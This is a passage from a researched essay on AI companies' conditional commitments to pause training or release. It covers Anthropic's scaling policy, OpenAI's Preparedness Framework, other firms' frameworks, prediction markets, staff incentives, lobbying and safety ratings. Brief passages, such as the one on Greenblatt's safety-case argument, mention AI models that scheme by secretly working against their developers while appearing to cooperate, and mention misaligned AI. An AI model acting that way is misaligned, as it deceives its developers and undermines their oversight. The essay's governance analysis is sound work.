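Suppose the security work takes twelve months and the model will be ready in nine. The policy then requires a three-month pause, as Hubinger said. But if Anthropic hires more engineers and finishes the work in nine months, there is no pause. Since Anthropic decides how many engineers to hire, Habryka was right that the condition was largely within the company's control. The condition still has some value, because the extra engineers would improve security. But meeting the ASL-3 standard on time would reveal little about whether Anthropic would pause when more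 spending could not get the work done in time.

#### The harder standard that Anthropic had not written

ASL-4 was different because nobody knew how to provide the safeguards Anthropic had sketched for it. Christiano expected security against determined states to be "extremely difficult" and thought that showing a model was safe would require new science. Karnofsky wrote that if transformative AI arrived within a few years, it was "not realistic" to have sufficient protective measures in time. Breakthroughs in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, might take decades.

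Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, reached a similar conclusion in January 2025 in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (Greenblatt, 2025). A high-assurance safety case is an auditable argument that an AI system poses very little risk of an existential catastrophe. Greenblatt thought there was a less than 20% chance that companies would make such a case before deploying AI that outperforms the best human experts. It would require security that could withstand the most capable states, which he thought no company was likely to achieve within four years, particularly without crippling its productivity. It would also require evidence that the model was not scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate.

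Christiano and Karnofsky supported these policies, while Greenblatt doubted that companies would follow them, but all three thought the safeguards for the most dangerous systems would be very hard to build in time. The argument that a good trigger should rarely fire is therefore plausible for ASL-3. It is much less plausible for ASL-4, because those safeguards depend on scientific discoveries, and a company cannot reliably make a discovery by a deadline by hiring more people. If development was fast, a serious ASL-4 standard would probably have required a long pause.

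But Anthropic had only promised to write that standard later. The critic in the MIRI thread pointed out that it could keep this promise with a short post defining ASL-4 and announcing that "Constitutional AI 2.0", an imagined successor to Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles, would deal with the danger. The defender accepted that the ASL-4 section was "an IOU" and expected controversy when Anthropic filled it in. The defender still thought it sensible to set the rules bit by bit, since nobody could see far ahead. That is a fair reason for delay, but it meant that Anthropic would write the most demanding condition when it was closer to having to obey it.

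### Would the company then stop?

Hubinger, who disclosed that he had helped draft Anthropic's policy, gave the most detailed hopeful account in an essay supporting responsible scaling policies. In it, AI companies first promise to stop at certain capabilities, and governments then turn those promises into law. By the time models might be able to seize control from people, the law requires developers to show that they understand what is going on inside a model. Companies that cannot do so are blocked from scaling and have to move resources into interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Hubinger called this one story of how things could go well and did not claim to expect it by default.

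Hubinger was optimistic partly because he argued that companies would accept strict conditions on future models, since people are more willing to give up potential future value than value they already have. This makes the promise easier to obtain but harder to keep, because by the time the trigger fires the value is no longer distant, and the company faces the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. His plan partly allows for this, since governments are meant to be enforcing the rules by then.

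Karnofsky also relied on governments. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, if developers built it soon on something like the current path, at 10% to 90%. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause backed by regulation. Since they did not, he feared that campaigning for one might produce a "partial pause", in which the more worried developers dropped out while the less worried raced ahead.

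He considered conditional commitments a good compromise because people who thought the danger remote could accept them too. He thought the most valuable step was getting people to agree that a pause needed preparation at all, and that they could revise the conditions afterwards. He also wrote that company policies alone were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter. These statements are evidence that he sincerely wanted pauses to be possible, but in them he did not predict that a company would stop by itself. They are consistent with his 2026 account that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal.

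A month earlier, an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory had argued for conditional rather than unconditional pauses. In the researcher's view, a later pause would give safety researchers more powerful models to study. People would also be willing to pause for longer, because more evidence of danger would have accumulated by then. And a conditional pause would meet less resistance because it did not require anyone to give up something they were already doing. The researcher acknowledged that a more complex rule was easier to game, but did not expect the leading companies to do so in the short term, because they seemed to care at least a bit about safety. However, the researcher wanted regulators to impose the pause, so the proposal is better evidence of what a laboratory employee would accept as law than of what the laboratory would do voluntarily.

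Like Christiano, all three writers looked to governments for at least part of the enforcement. That left open what a company should do if its trigger fired before governments had acted. A defender of the Future of Life Institute's open letter raised this problem in reply to Hubinger, writing that a company that pauses until it believes its model is safe faces the same competitive pressure that drove it to scale. That pressure discourages the company from pausing and encourages it to end the pause early. The commenter wanted outside bodies to hold back the next model until the developer had shown them it was safe.

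Campos called METR's escape clause the "white knight clause" because it would let a developer proceed on the grounds that its rivals were worse. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version. He argued that no company sees itself as the villain. To justify carrying on, he predicted, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would each claim that they had to be at the frontier to solve alignment, and Meta and Mistral would claim that their openly released models prevented a concentration of power. Given the companies' record, he said, they would not adopt ambitious policies without government intervention. He expected them to push for weak rules by arguing that pausing was unrealistic and would hurt innovation or the country's position in an international race.

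Campos's forecast differed partly from Habryka's. If companies write only weak policies, they can keep every promise and still never face a costly pause. Campos's criticism of the white knight clause concerns companies that have made a demanding promise and then look for a way out. A sincere developer might also use the clause because it believed its rivals were more dangerous. The clause would therefore not help outsiders tell sincere developers from those looking for a way out.

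Mowshowitz gave Anthropic more credit. He thought its promises to delay releases would constrain it, because releasing a model depended on meeting specified tests, but that its promises to pause training would not, because Anthropic could implement the security measures whenever it chose. He praised the commitment to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause, and saw signs, which he did not describe, that Anthropic had already begun to act on it. "Conditional Pause Commitments" was one of the names he would have accepted for these policies.

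Mowshowitz also pointed out a dilemma in the rule that let Anthropic dismiss a test as too cautious and resume training. The rule invited abuse, but if staff could never cancel a false alarm, they would try to avoid raising one. He evaluated the policy as though he did not trust Anthropic, because other companies might copy it and their leaders might not deserve trust.

Greenblatt made the most direct forecast about Anthropic in a comment on its 2023 announcement of the policy. He doubted that the company would pause until it had sufficient safeguards, at least if powerful AI arrived as soon as Amodei expected. He thought the statement that the policy "implicitly" required a pause might be technically true, but that Anthropic had presented it in a way that misled the AI safety community. He also doubted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would hold the company to its word. At the time, the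 Trust had appointed one member of Anthropic's board, though it was entitled to appoint three of the five.

Greenblatt thought that pausing until safeguards were sufficient would be too cautious given what other developers were doing, so his forecast was not simply an accusation of bad faith. He also considered the policies and governance of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek clearly worse than Anthropic's, and did not expect OpenAI to keep to the spirit of its framework if development was fast. He complained that people believed Anthropic would stop when it probably would not, and that the company's language encouraged this belief.

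### Employees who would lose by a pause

Even if a chief executive wanted to pause, employees could make it difficult. A LessWrong contributor made this argument after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and employees threatened to leave en masse for a competitor. A pause would hit the people who train frontier models hardest. Their projects would stop, some would have little to do, and some might fear losing their jobs. They are also the people rivals would most like to hire.

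A company that expects to lose these people has a reason never to begin a pause. If they leave, they take their skills to a rival, which may then advance faster. The pause would therefore harm the company more, and leave the world less safe, than its leaders had hoped. Resuming training would not easily undo the damage, because the staff would already have gone.

Shares add to the problem because employees who receive part of their pay in them have a stake in the company's growth. If a hypothetical researcher held shares worth $2 million and a long pause would halve their value, supporting the pause would cost her $1 million, even if her salary continued. She might still support it because she feared the model, but the company's promise would cost her money she might never have agreed to give up.

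Forum contributors proposed several remedies:

- **Pay:** compensate employees mainly in money that would keep its value during a pause, and buy back shares they already hold.
- **Notice:** warn staff well in advance that a pause may be coming.
- **Other work:** give each employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if training stops.
- **Leave:** offer people who cannot usefully move several years of paid time off.

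Some contributors doubted that a company could switch large numbers of people to safety research in a few days or weeks. They argued that it would be hard to plan in detail because the useful work would depend on what had caused the pause. Others replied that software companies reorganise all the time, and that people who maintain servers or clean data could carry on much as before, so only a relatively small group of researchers would need new projects. Another suggestion was to increase the share of safety work gradually as models became more dangerous, until it took up at least half of the company's resources.

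Costly preparations, such as buying back shares or paying employees to stay at home, would make a promise to pause more believable. Anthropic's commitment to manage its "plans and finances" for a pause was broad enough to include such measures but did not mention employees' pay.

A LessWrong contributor assumed that AI developers had practically no plans for a pause, but admitted knowing almost nothing about their internal governance. An Anthropic employee objected, writing that the company would prefer to meet its ASL-3 commitments before training an ASL-3 model, but that "we have of course also thought about and discussed what we'd do" if that didn't happen. The employee expected a pause to be stressful, mainly because of the circumstances that made it necessary, and knew of no public statement by Anthropic about its plans.

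Greenblatt had the impression that many Anthropic employees had not thought about whether the company would pause, and believed it would be much more cautious than he found plausible. This is compatible with the employee's account, because a few people can discuss a plan that most of their colleagues never consider. The employee's statement is some evidence against the view that nobody at Anthropic took the promise seriously. But discussing a pause is easy, and the employee did not say what the company had decided.

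Staff also have a reason not to say publicly that they expect their company to tolerate only a short delay. An employee who put the limit at two weeks would make the company sound reckless, even if its rivals would tolerate less. Outsiders who care about safety may hesitate too, for fear that companies will treat a prediction of weak safeguards as permission to adopt them. Public statements from either group may therefore overstate how long companies would be willing to wait.

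### The few numbers on a pause

Hubinger, Karnofsky, Christiano and Campos gave no probability that Anthropic would pause. The clearest numbers come from a Manifold market, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them...*, which Habryka opened after his exchange with Hubinger. Traders bet on whether those commitments would lead Anthropic to stop scaling for a month or more. In the days after the market opened, the critic in the MIRI thread reported that it stood at 35% and became somewhat more willing to believe that the security commitment was concrete. The market had fallen to 21% by February 2025 and stood at 11% in October 2025, after Anthropic had reached the threshold without pausing.

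A price of 35% was far from negligible for a step Habryka had struggled to imagine. However, traders were betting play money, and the market combined all three forecasts. The chance of a pause is the product of three probabilities: that a model reaches the threshold, that the safeguards are then late, and that the company then stops. Very different companies can therefore have the same price, as these invented figures show.

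| Company | Threshold reached | Safeguards late | Company stops | Chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually prepared, always keeps its word | 100% | 35% | 100% | 35% |
| Often late, keeps its word half the time | 100% | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Always late, usually breaks its word | 100% | 100% | 35% | 35% |

A falling price is just as ambiguous, because traders may have learned either that Anthropic's security was improving or that the company was less willing to pause than they had thought. A market would measure credibility directly only if traders were betting on whether the company would pause if the safeguards were late.

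One commenter on Manifold thought it fairly likely that Anthropic would pause for a month or two, make a token effort to improve safety and resume, but put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems with the confidence the stakes demanded at about 5%. Another market, Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, counted a pause of any length but required a public announcement that all training runs above a certain size had stopped. In the discussion that led to Habryka's market, one participant did not know whether Anthropic would tell the public if it paused internally.

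Habryka and Hubinger were to decide together whether Anthropic had paused because of its security commitments, and other researchers would settle any disagreement. Habryka said that if Anthropic replaced the commitments, a pause under the new ones would count if they were at least roughly as strong in every respect. If they were stronger in some ways and weaker in others, he would resolve the market as "No", because the original commitments would not really have mattered. A trader who expected Anthropic to rewrite its commitments before they became hard to keep therefore had a reason to bet against a pause.

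## 2023 to 2025: what the promise earned the companies that made it

Anthropic could benefit from its promise as soon as people believed it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, later wrote that the company and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were considering harder rules. He thought it plausible, but could not confirm, that the promise had also helped Anthropic raise money from safety-conscious investors. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces these claims along with replies from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee.

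The benefits show who was relying on the promise, and therefore how much Anthropic could lose by breaking it. They would not show that Anthropic was insincere, even if the whole list were accurate. In the worked example, Alder and Birch both gained 10 by promising, although only Birch would have paused.

### Recruits and staff

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, gives the best-known account of the promise's value in recruitment. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for "some responsible or positive practice X". When these candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X.

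Amodei is describing his own conversations, but he gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the story. He also does not say that X was ever the promise to pause. It could have been something else, such as published safety research. In a review of the essay, Mowshowitz worried that candidates might mention X to seem a good cultural fit, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance.

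The promise's effect is also hard to separate from that of Anthropic's existing reputation. In July 2023, two months before the company published its policy, Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) described it as known for being slow and careful to deploy its technology. Some people who joined later would presumably have joined without the promise.

Thomas's statement is better evidence because he was conceding a point against his employer. He agreed that the policy "definitely played some role" in recruiting people concerned about safety, though he thought Anthropic's talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered significantly more. So the promise probably helped with recruitment, but nobody has published an estimate of how many people it attracted.

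The policy was also a message to people who already worked at Anthropic. In his remarks at the UK summit, Amodei said he had spent 10–20% of his time on it for three months and written several drafts from scratch, while a co-founder had spent half their time on it. He thought this sent staff a meaningful signal that the leadership was committed. His share comes to roughly 6 to 13 working days. That is a significant amount of time for a chief executive, but one who never intended to pause could easily have spent it too.

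#### What employees told Oliver Habryka

Staff could use the promise to answer people who thought they should not be working at an AI company. Habryka says he asked Anthropic employees about what he saw as a broken promise not to advance AI capabilities. Many denied that Anthropic had broken it, and in almost every conversation they told him that the scaling policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. He says they told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them "to a mast", like Ulysses.

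According to Habryka, some employees were more specific, saying they were aiming for security that could withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not achieve it. He believes these assurances gave senior staff "social license" to work at Anthropic and got critics to leave them alone.

Habryka was a longstanding critic recalling private conversations after the company had dropped the promise. But he exempted Karnofsky, whose statements he considered consistent over time, so a general grudge is a less likely explanation for his account. Ruben Bloom, another member of the LessWrong community, similarly said that employees had told him in 2022 he could worry less because Anthropic would not push the frontier, and that the policy later replaced that assurance as the company's story about safety.

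Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans as a result. He could not remember encountering such a promise himself. The written example critics cite most often is a 2023 comment in which Evan Hubinger told a sceptic that the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pausing were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant only that the text stated the conditions clearly, not that it would never change.

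Thomas agreed that critics had taken Hubinger's comment out of context, but he thought it likely that employees had used the policy to dismiss critics in other cases. He wrote that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, and much of the policy's original text, had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism, although he remembered saying fairly openly that he thought a unilateral pause was unlikely.

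Together, these accounts make it likely that employees often described the promise as firmer than it was, and that this made their work easier to defend. There is much less evidence about what listeners did as a result. One LessWrong commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise, but gave no examples.

### Customers and investors

There is little evidence that the promise won Anthropic customers. Amodei describes an effect on recruitment and writes only that a similar one "sometimes" occurs with customers. A business might well prefer a careful supplier, but it could be paying for reliable products or good data protection, neither of which depends on whether Anthropic would stop training.

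The claim about investors is even weaker. Thomas declined to comment on internal fundraising and pointed out that Anthropic's first major funding round came well before the policy. The policy therefore couldn't have helped with that round, though it might have helped with later ones. A credible promise to stop would have been a drawback for an investor who cared only about returns, so any benefit would have had to come from investors who valued safety for its own sake or thought a pause unlikely.

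Amodei also claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to do what its mission required. If so, anything the company gained from customers and investors by being cautious has to be weighed against those losses.

### Lawmakers

Ó hÉigeartaigh's charge about regulation is more serious, because the public would be harmed if voluntary promises had led officials to hold off on strict rules.

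Habryka made a related argument about the people who might have lobbied for those rules. He wrote that in 2023 the AI safety community had to choose between pressing governments to slow AI development directly and building the tests and company commitments that might justify slowing it later. He estimated that about 60% of the community's talent and funding went to the second plan. Others thought he was exaggerating. Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no interest among policymakers in limiting the size of training runs. If so, the voluntary promises had little to displace.

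Anthropic said company policies were meant to become a template for laws. Amodei had called for legislation before his company made its promise. At a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, he warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to produce and urged Congress to act, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). At the UK summit that November, he said the new policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He hoped governments would turn their best parts into testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight.

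California's SB 1047 tested this position in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and follow them. In July, Anthropic asked the bill's sponsor to remove most enforcement that could happen before any harm. The request was significant because Anthropic had promised to pause, and a pause is useful only before the harm. On 21 August, after amendments, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it in September.

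In June 2025, Amodei argued against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that he wanted a national rule requiring developers of the most capable models to publish their testing methods, their steps to reduce risk and their criteria for release. Anthropic already published this information under its own policy. The policy was therefore working to some extent as a prototype for regulation, but he wanted to copy its disclosure requirements without its duty to stop. He may have been asking for what he thought Congress would accept while it was considering the ban.

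Anthropic's record does not look like an attempt to keep all regulation away, a suspicion that fits some of its competitors better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to reduce their lobbying against state rules on AI safety, and described Anthropic as relatively supportive of such rules. Both companies had also published safety frameworks by then. Their lobbying shows that they wanted fewer binding rules, but not that their voluntary promises helped them avoid any.

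To show that the commitments made regulation less likely, critics would need evidence such as an official who dropped a proposal because companies had already promised to behave well. Ó hÉigeartaigh offered none in his exchange with Thomas, who asked how the company's description of its commitments was supposed to have had that effect. Thomas said the aim had been to make regulation more likely by showing that such commitments worked. He conceded that this had failed, partly because politics had changed and few other companies had adopted much of substance, and partly because it was hard to set sensible thresholds years in advance. He counted learning about the difficulty with thresholds as a partial success, because he thought it better to find a flaw in a voluntary policy than in a law.

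### Rival companies

Amodei's recruiting story is part of an argument he calls the "race to the top". One company adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it. Recruits, and sometimes customers or journalists, then favour that company, so its competitors copy the practice. The industry ends up safer without being forced to change. Amodei stresses that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

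If the race works, the first company's advantage is temporary because its rivals catch up. A company that cared only about the advantage would not want that to happen. Amodei asks recruits to tell competitors why they chose Anthropic, which helps those competitors copy it and fits his stated aim. But the request also spreads the news that Anthropic is winning good candidates, so it is only modest evidence of his motives.

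Frameworks spread after Anthropic published the first one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have them. But a company can adopt a framework without doing what it describes. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that he had moved away from expecting companies to compete over the text of their policies. He now expected committed employees at some companies to do good work in the spirit of a policy, and other companies to match the visible parts of that work.

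Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its competitors, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one for safety and one for more powerful AI. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate.

Other critics suspect that safety-minded companies want to burden their competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear. A law can put smaller competitors at a disadvantage even if it costs every developer the same amount. Suppose required audits and reports cost each developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 20% for one with sales of $100 million. The large company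 might welcome the law even though it also has to pay.

This logic applies less well to a promise to pause. A voluntary promise restricts only the company that makes it, and rivals gain if that company stops. Even if governments made the pause compulsory, the trigger would be a dangerous capability, which the leading developers would normally reach first. A company trying to hold back smaller rivals would do better to lobby for rules that require expensive paperwork. The suspicion therefore explains Anthropic's interest in some regulations more plausibly than its promise to pause.

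### What the published ratings rewarded

In 2024, outside groups began publishing grades for companies' safety policies, partly to encourage companies to compete on safety. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a scale from A to F. A company whose promise earned a high grade could show that grade to recruits and officials, so it matters whether the graders assessed what companies wrote or what they did.

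SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, graded only the text of companies' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework received 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the criterion to the highest possible standard. Simeon Campos, who had criticised Anthropic's policy in 2023, was a co-author.

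Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, 20 percentage points more than Anthropic.

SaferAI scored firm commitments higher than phrases such as "we may consider", so a company could raise its score by making a stronger promise, whether or not it meant to keep it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations. They cite xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model's testing.

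For the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Some areas concern conduct, such as the tests a company has run and how its models perform on safety benchmarks. The Safety Frameworks area covers published policies. The institute could not independently verify what companies told it, and it is also an advocate, as its 2023 open letter showed.

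| Rating of the safety framework | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, 2025 | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |

The two groups ranked Google DeepMind and Meta differently. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, because its framework described threats in more detail and Google DeepMind's left more to the company's discretion. In the institute's overall results for December 2025, which also considered conduct, Google DeepMind scored 2.08 and Meta 1.10 on a scale where an A is worth 4.

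Between the two editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, but its grade for Safety Frameworks rose. In the later edition (2026), one reviewer complained that the withdrawal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse it. Reviewers also credited the company with detailed definitions of risk and with outside reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic's overall score was almost unchanged at 2.66, down from 2.67.

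The panel's membership had changed slightly and Anthropic had revised much else in its policy, so the comparison does not show how much the promise alone affected the grade. Reviewers may have considered the withdrawal a serious loss but thought the new measures outweighed it. Still, a company that cared only about its grade would have learned that it could drop its most demanding commitment and stay in first place.

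## 2024 and 2025: other companies adopt the promise, and laws begin to refer to it

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, many of the companies that SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute graded had promised to write a safety framework. The British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more companies joined later.

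Each signatory agreed to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the companies also committed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep risks below those thresholds.

That sentence covers both training and release, so on paper sixteen companies made a conditional pause commitment on the same day. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments to halt models. Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, said in The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) that the commitments would ensure "transparency and accountability". But the companies had yet to define the thresholds, in consultation with governments and others, and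 a company that chose a very high threshold would give up little.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed frameworks, as METR noted that August. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, ten of the original sixteen companies had published one, as had two of the four that joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu among those that had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. At least five of the original sixteen therefore missed the deadline.

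Publishing a document is much easier than pausing, and outsiders can check whether a company met a deadline more easily than whether a model reached a capability threshold. A company that failed to publish on time therefore gave people little reason to expect it to keep its promise to pause. Publishing on time is only weak evidence that a company would pause, because a company that would never pause could also publish on time.

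### What the published frameworks commit companies to

For the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine common elements and quoted the relevant passages. Nine of the frameworks had conditions for halting release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for release, and Magic and NVIDIA only for development. Cohere had neither.

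METR recorded whether a framework contained such a clause, but not how firm the clause was. SaferAI's study did score firmness, and the median framework received 18%. The wording varies widely. Microsoft wrote that if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, it would "pause development and deployment" until its methods were adequate. G42 wrote that it would restrict release if its protections against misuse were inadequate, and pause work on further capabilities if its security was inadequate. Google DeepMind gave examples of when it would consider a model safe enough for "further development or deployment", leaving readers to infer that it would otherwise stop.

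The table compares five of the frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Some provisions in the last column are explicit exceptions, and others are wording that a company could use to avoid a pause.

| Framework | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | Ways around a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready | Release, and training of equally or more capable models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve temporary measures | Temporary measures that give equal assurance; lower safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones |
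| OpenAI, version 2 | High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | Release at High; development too at Critical | Chief executive or a person they designate; the board can reverse the decision | Lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" and the risk is not acceptable | Release or further development | The company, through its own risk assessment | Security may count as adequate if it matches that of similar models |
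| Meta | A model appears to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Development; release stops at a lower threshold | The company, through its own threat modelling | The model may not count if others offer the same help |
| xAI | A model fails a limit on harmful answers or dishonesty | Release | The company, using its own criteria | xAI describes thresholds that it "may utilize" |

Meta's clause could take effect earliest. If a model appeared to make a catastrophic attack possible, Meta would pause development while it investigated whether other obstacles would still prevent the attack. If it found such obstacles, it would add the new scenarios to its framework and assess the model again. If it found none, it would not develop the model further until it had adequate mitigations. Meta had therefore promised to pause even over what might prove to be a false alarm, which most of the other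 companies had avoided promising.

xAI had the most precise limits. To qualify for release, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. These limits are easy to check, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass the second. They also measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do. xAI could meet the first by training a highly capable model to refuse, although anyone who stole the weights might be able to undo that training.

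Anthropic had made its promise more flexible since 2023. If the ASL-3 safeguards were late, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of a model's answers. Anthropic would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the problem was security, only "in the unlikely event" that such measures were inadequate. In 2023 it had called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints", but by version 2.2 it evidently expected to handle delays in meeting them without withdrawing a model or deleting its weights.

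The clause on training remained strict. If a model required ASL-3 security that was not in place, Anthropic would monitor any new model during pretraining. If the new model became equally capable, Anthropic would pause training until it had implemented the full security standard and established that the standard was sufficient.

### OpenAI's duty to halt at the Critical level

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, dropped the Low and Medium ratings and kept High and Critical. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

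If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate security during development and sufficient safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". This duty applies in all three areas OpenAI tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

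A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI set two alternative tests for self-improvement. The first, which it called a leading indicator, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The second, a lagging indicator, is met when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means four, OpenAI would have built about four new generations by the time it met this test. To halt sooner, it would have to decide that an agent had become superhuman, which is a matter of judgement.

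Read literally, the word "specified" means the halt ends once OpenAI has described adequate safeguards, which is easier than building them. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires any Critical model to have sufficient safeguards during development, so a written plan would not satisfy the whole document. In 2023, OpenAI had allowed itself to keep working on a Critical model to make it safer, but the new clause does not include that exception.

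OpenAI did not expect to apply the clause as written. It said that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. A sceptic can fairly object that a promise is worth little if its maker plans to rewrite it before it takes effect. The more favourable reading is that nobody could yet write a good standard for such models, so OpenAI committed to stopping by default until it had one. This gives the company a reason to write the standard early.

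The update had not come by 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. The company then paused some of its work, and the 2025 wording was still the standard for judging whether it had done enough.

#### Who decides, and how sure they have to be

As in 2023, the chief executive or a person they designate makes the final decision, with or without the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, though a committee of the board can review the decision and the board can reverse it. Company leaders appoint the group's members to one-year terms, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The people who would lose most commercially from a halt are therefore the first to decide whether to halt.

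OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not by test results alone. This lets it disregard a flawed test, but also makes it easier to explain away an unwelcome result. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, found the new version clearly better than the old one in some respects, particularly its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. The critique still concluded that the new version "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally did not state how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

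Fortune (2025) reported the new version as a loosening, since OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models after taking steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". The change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 framework already let OpenAI release a model with dangerous abilities if its mitigations brought the rating down to Medium. In 2025 OpenAI stopped re-rating models after adding safeguards, a method it called flawed, and began assessing each safeguard separately. But it also replaced a fixed level that outsiders could have held it to with the vaguer requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

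### What happens when a rival goes first

OpenAI's 2023 framework had no exception for competitors, but the 2025 version does. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must then meet these conditions:

- **Risk:** OpenAI concludes that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
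- **Disclosure:** it publicly acknowledges the change.
- **Relative safety:** it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

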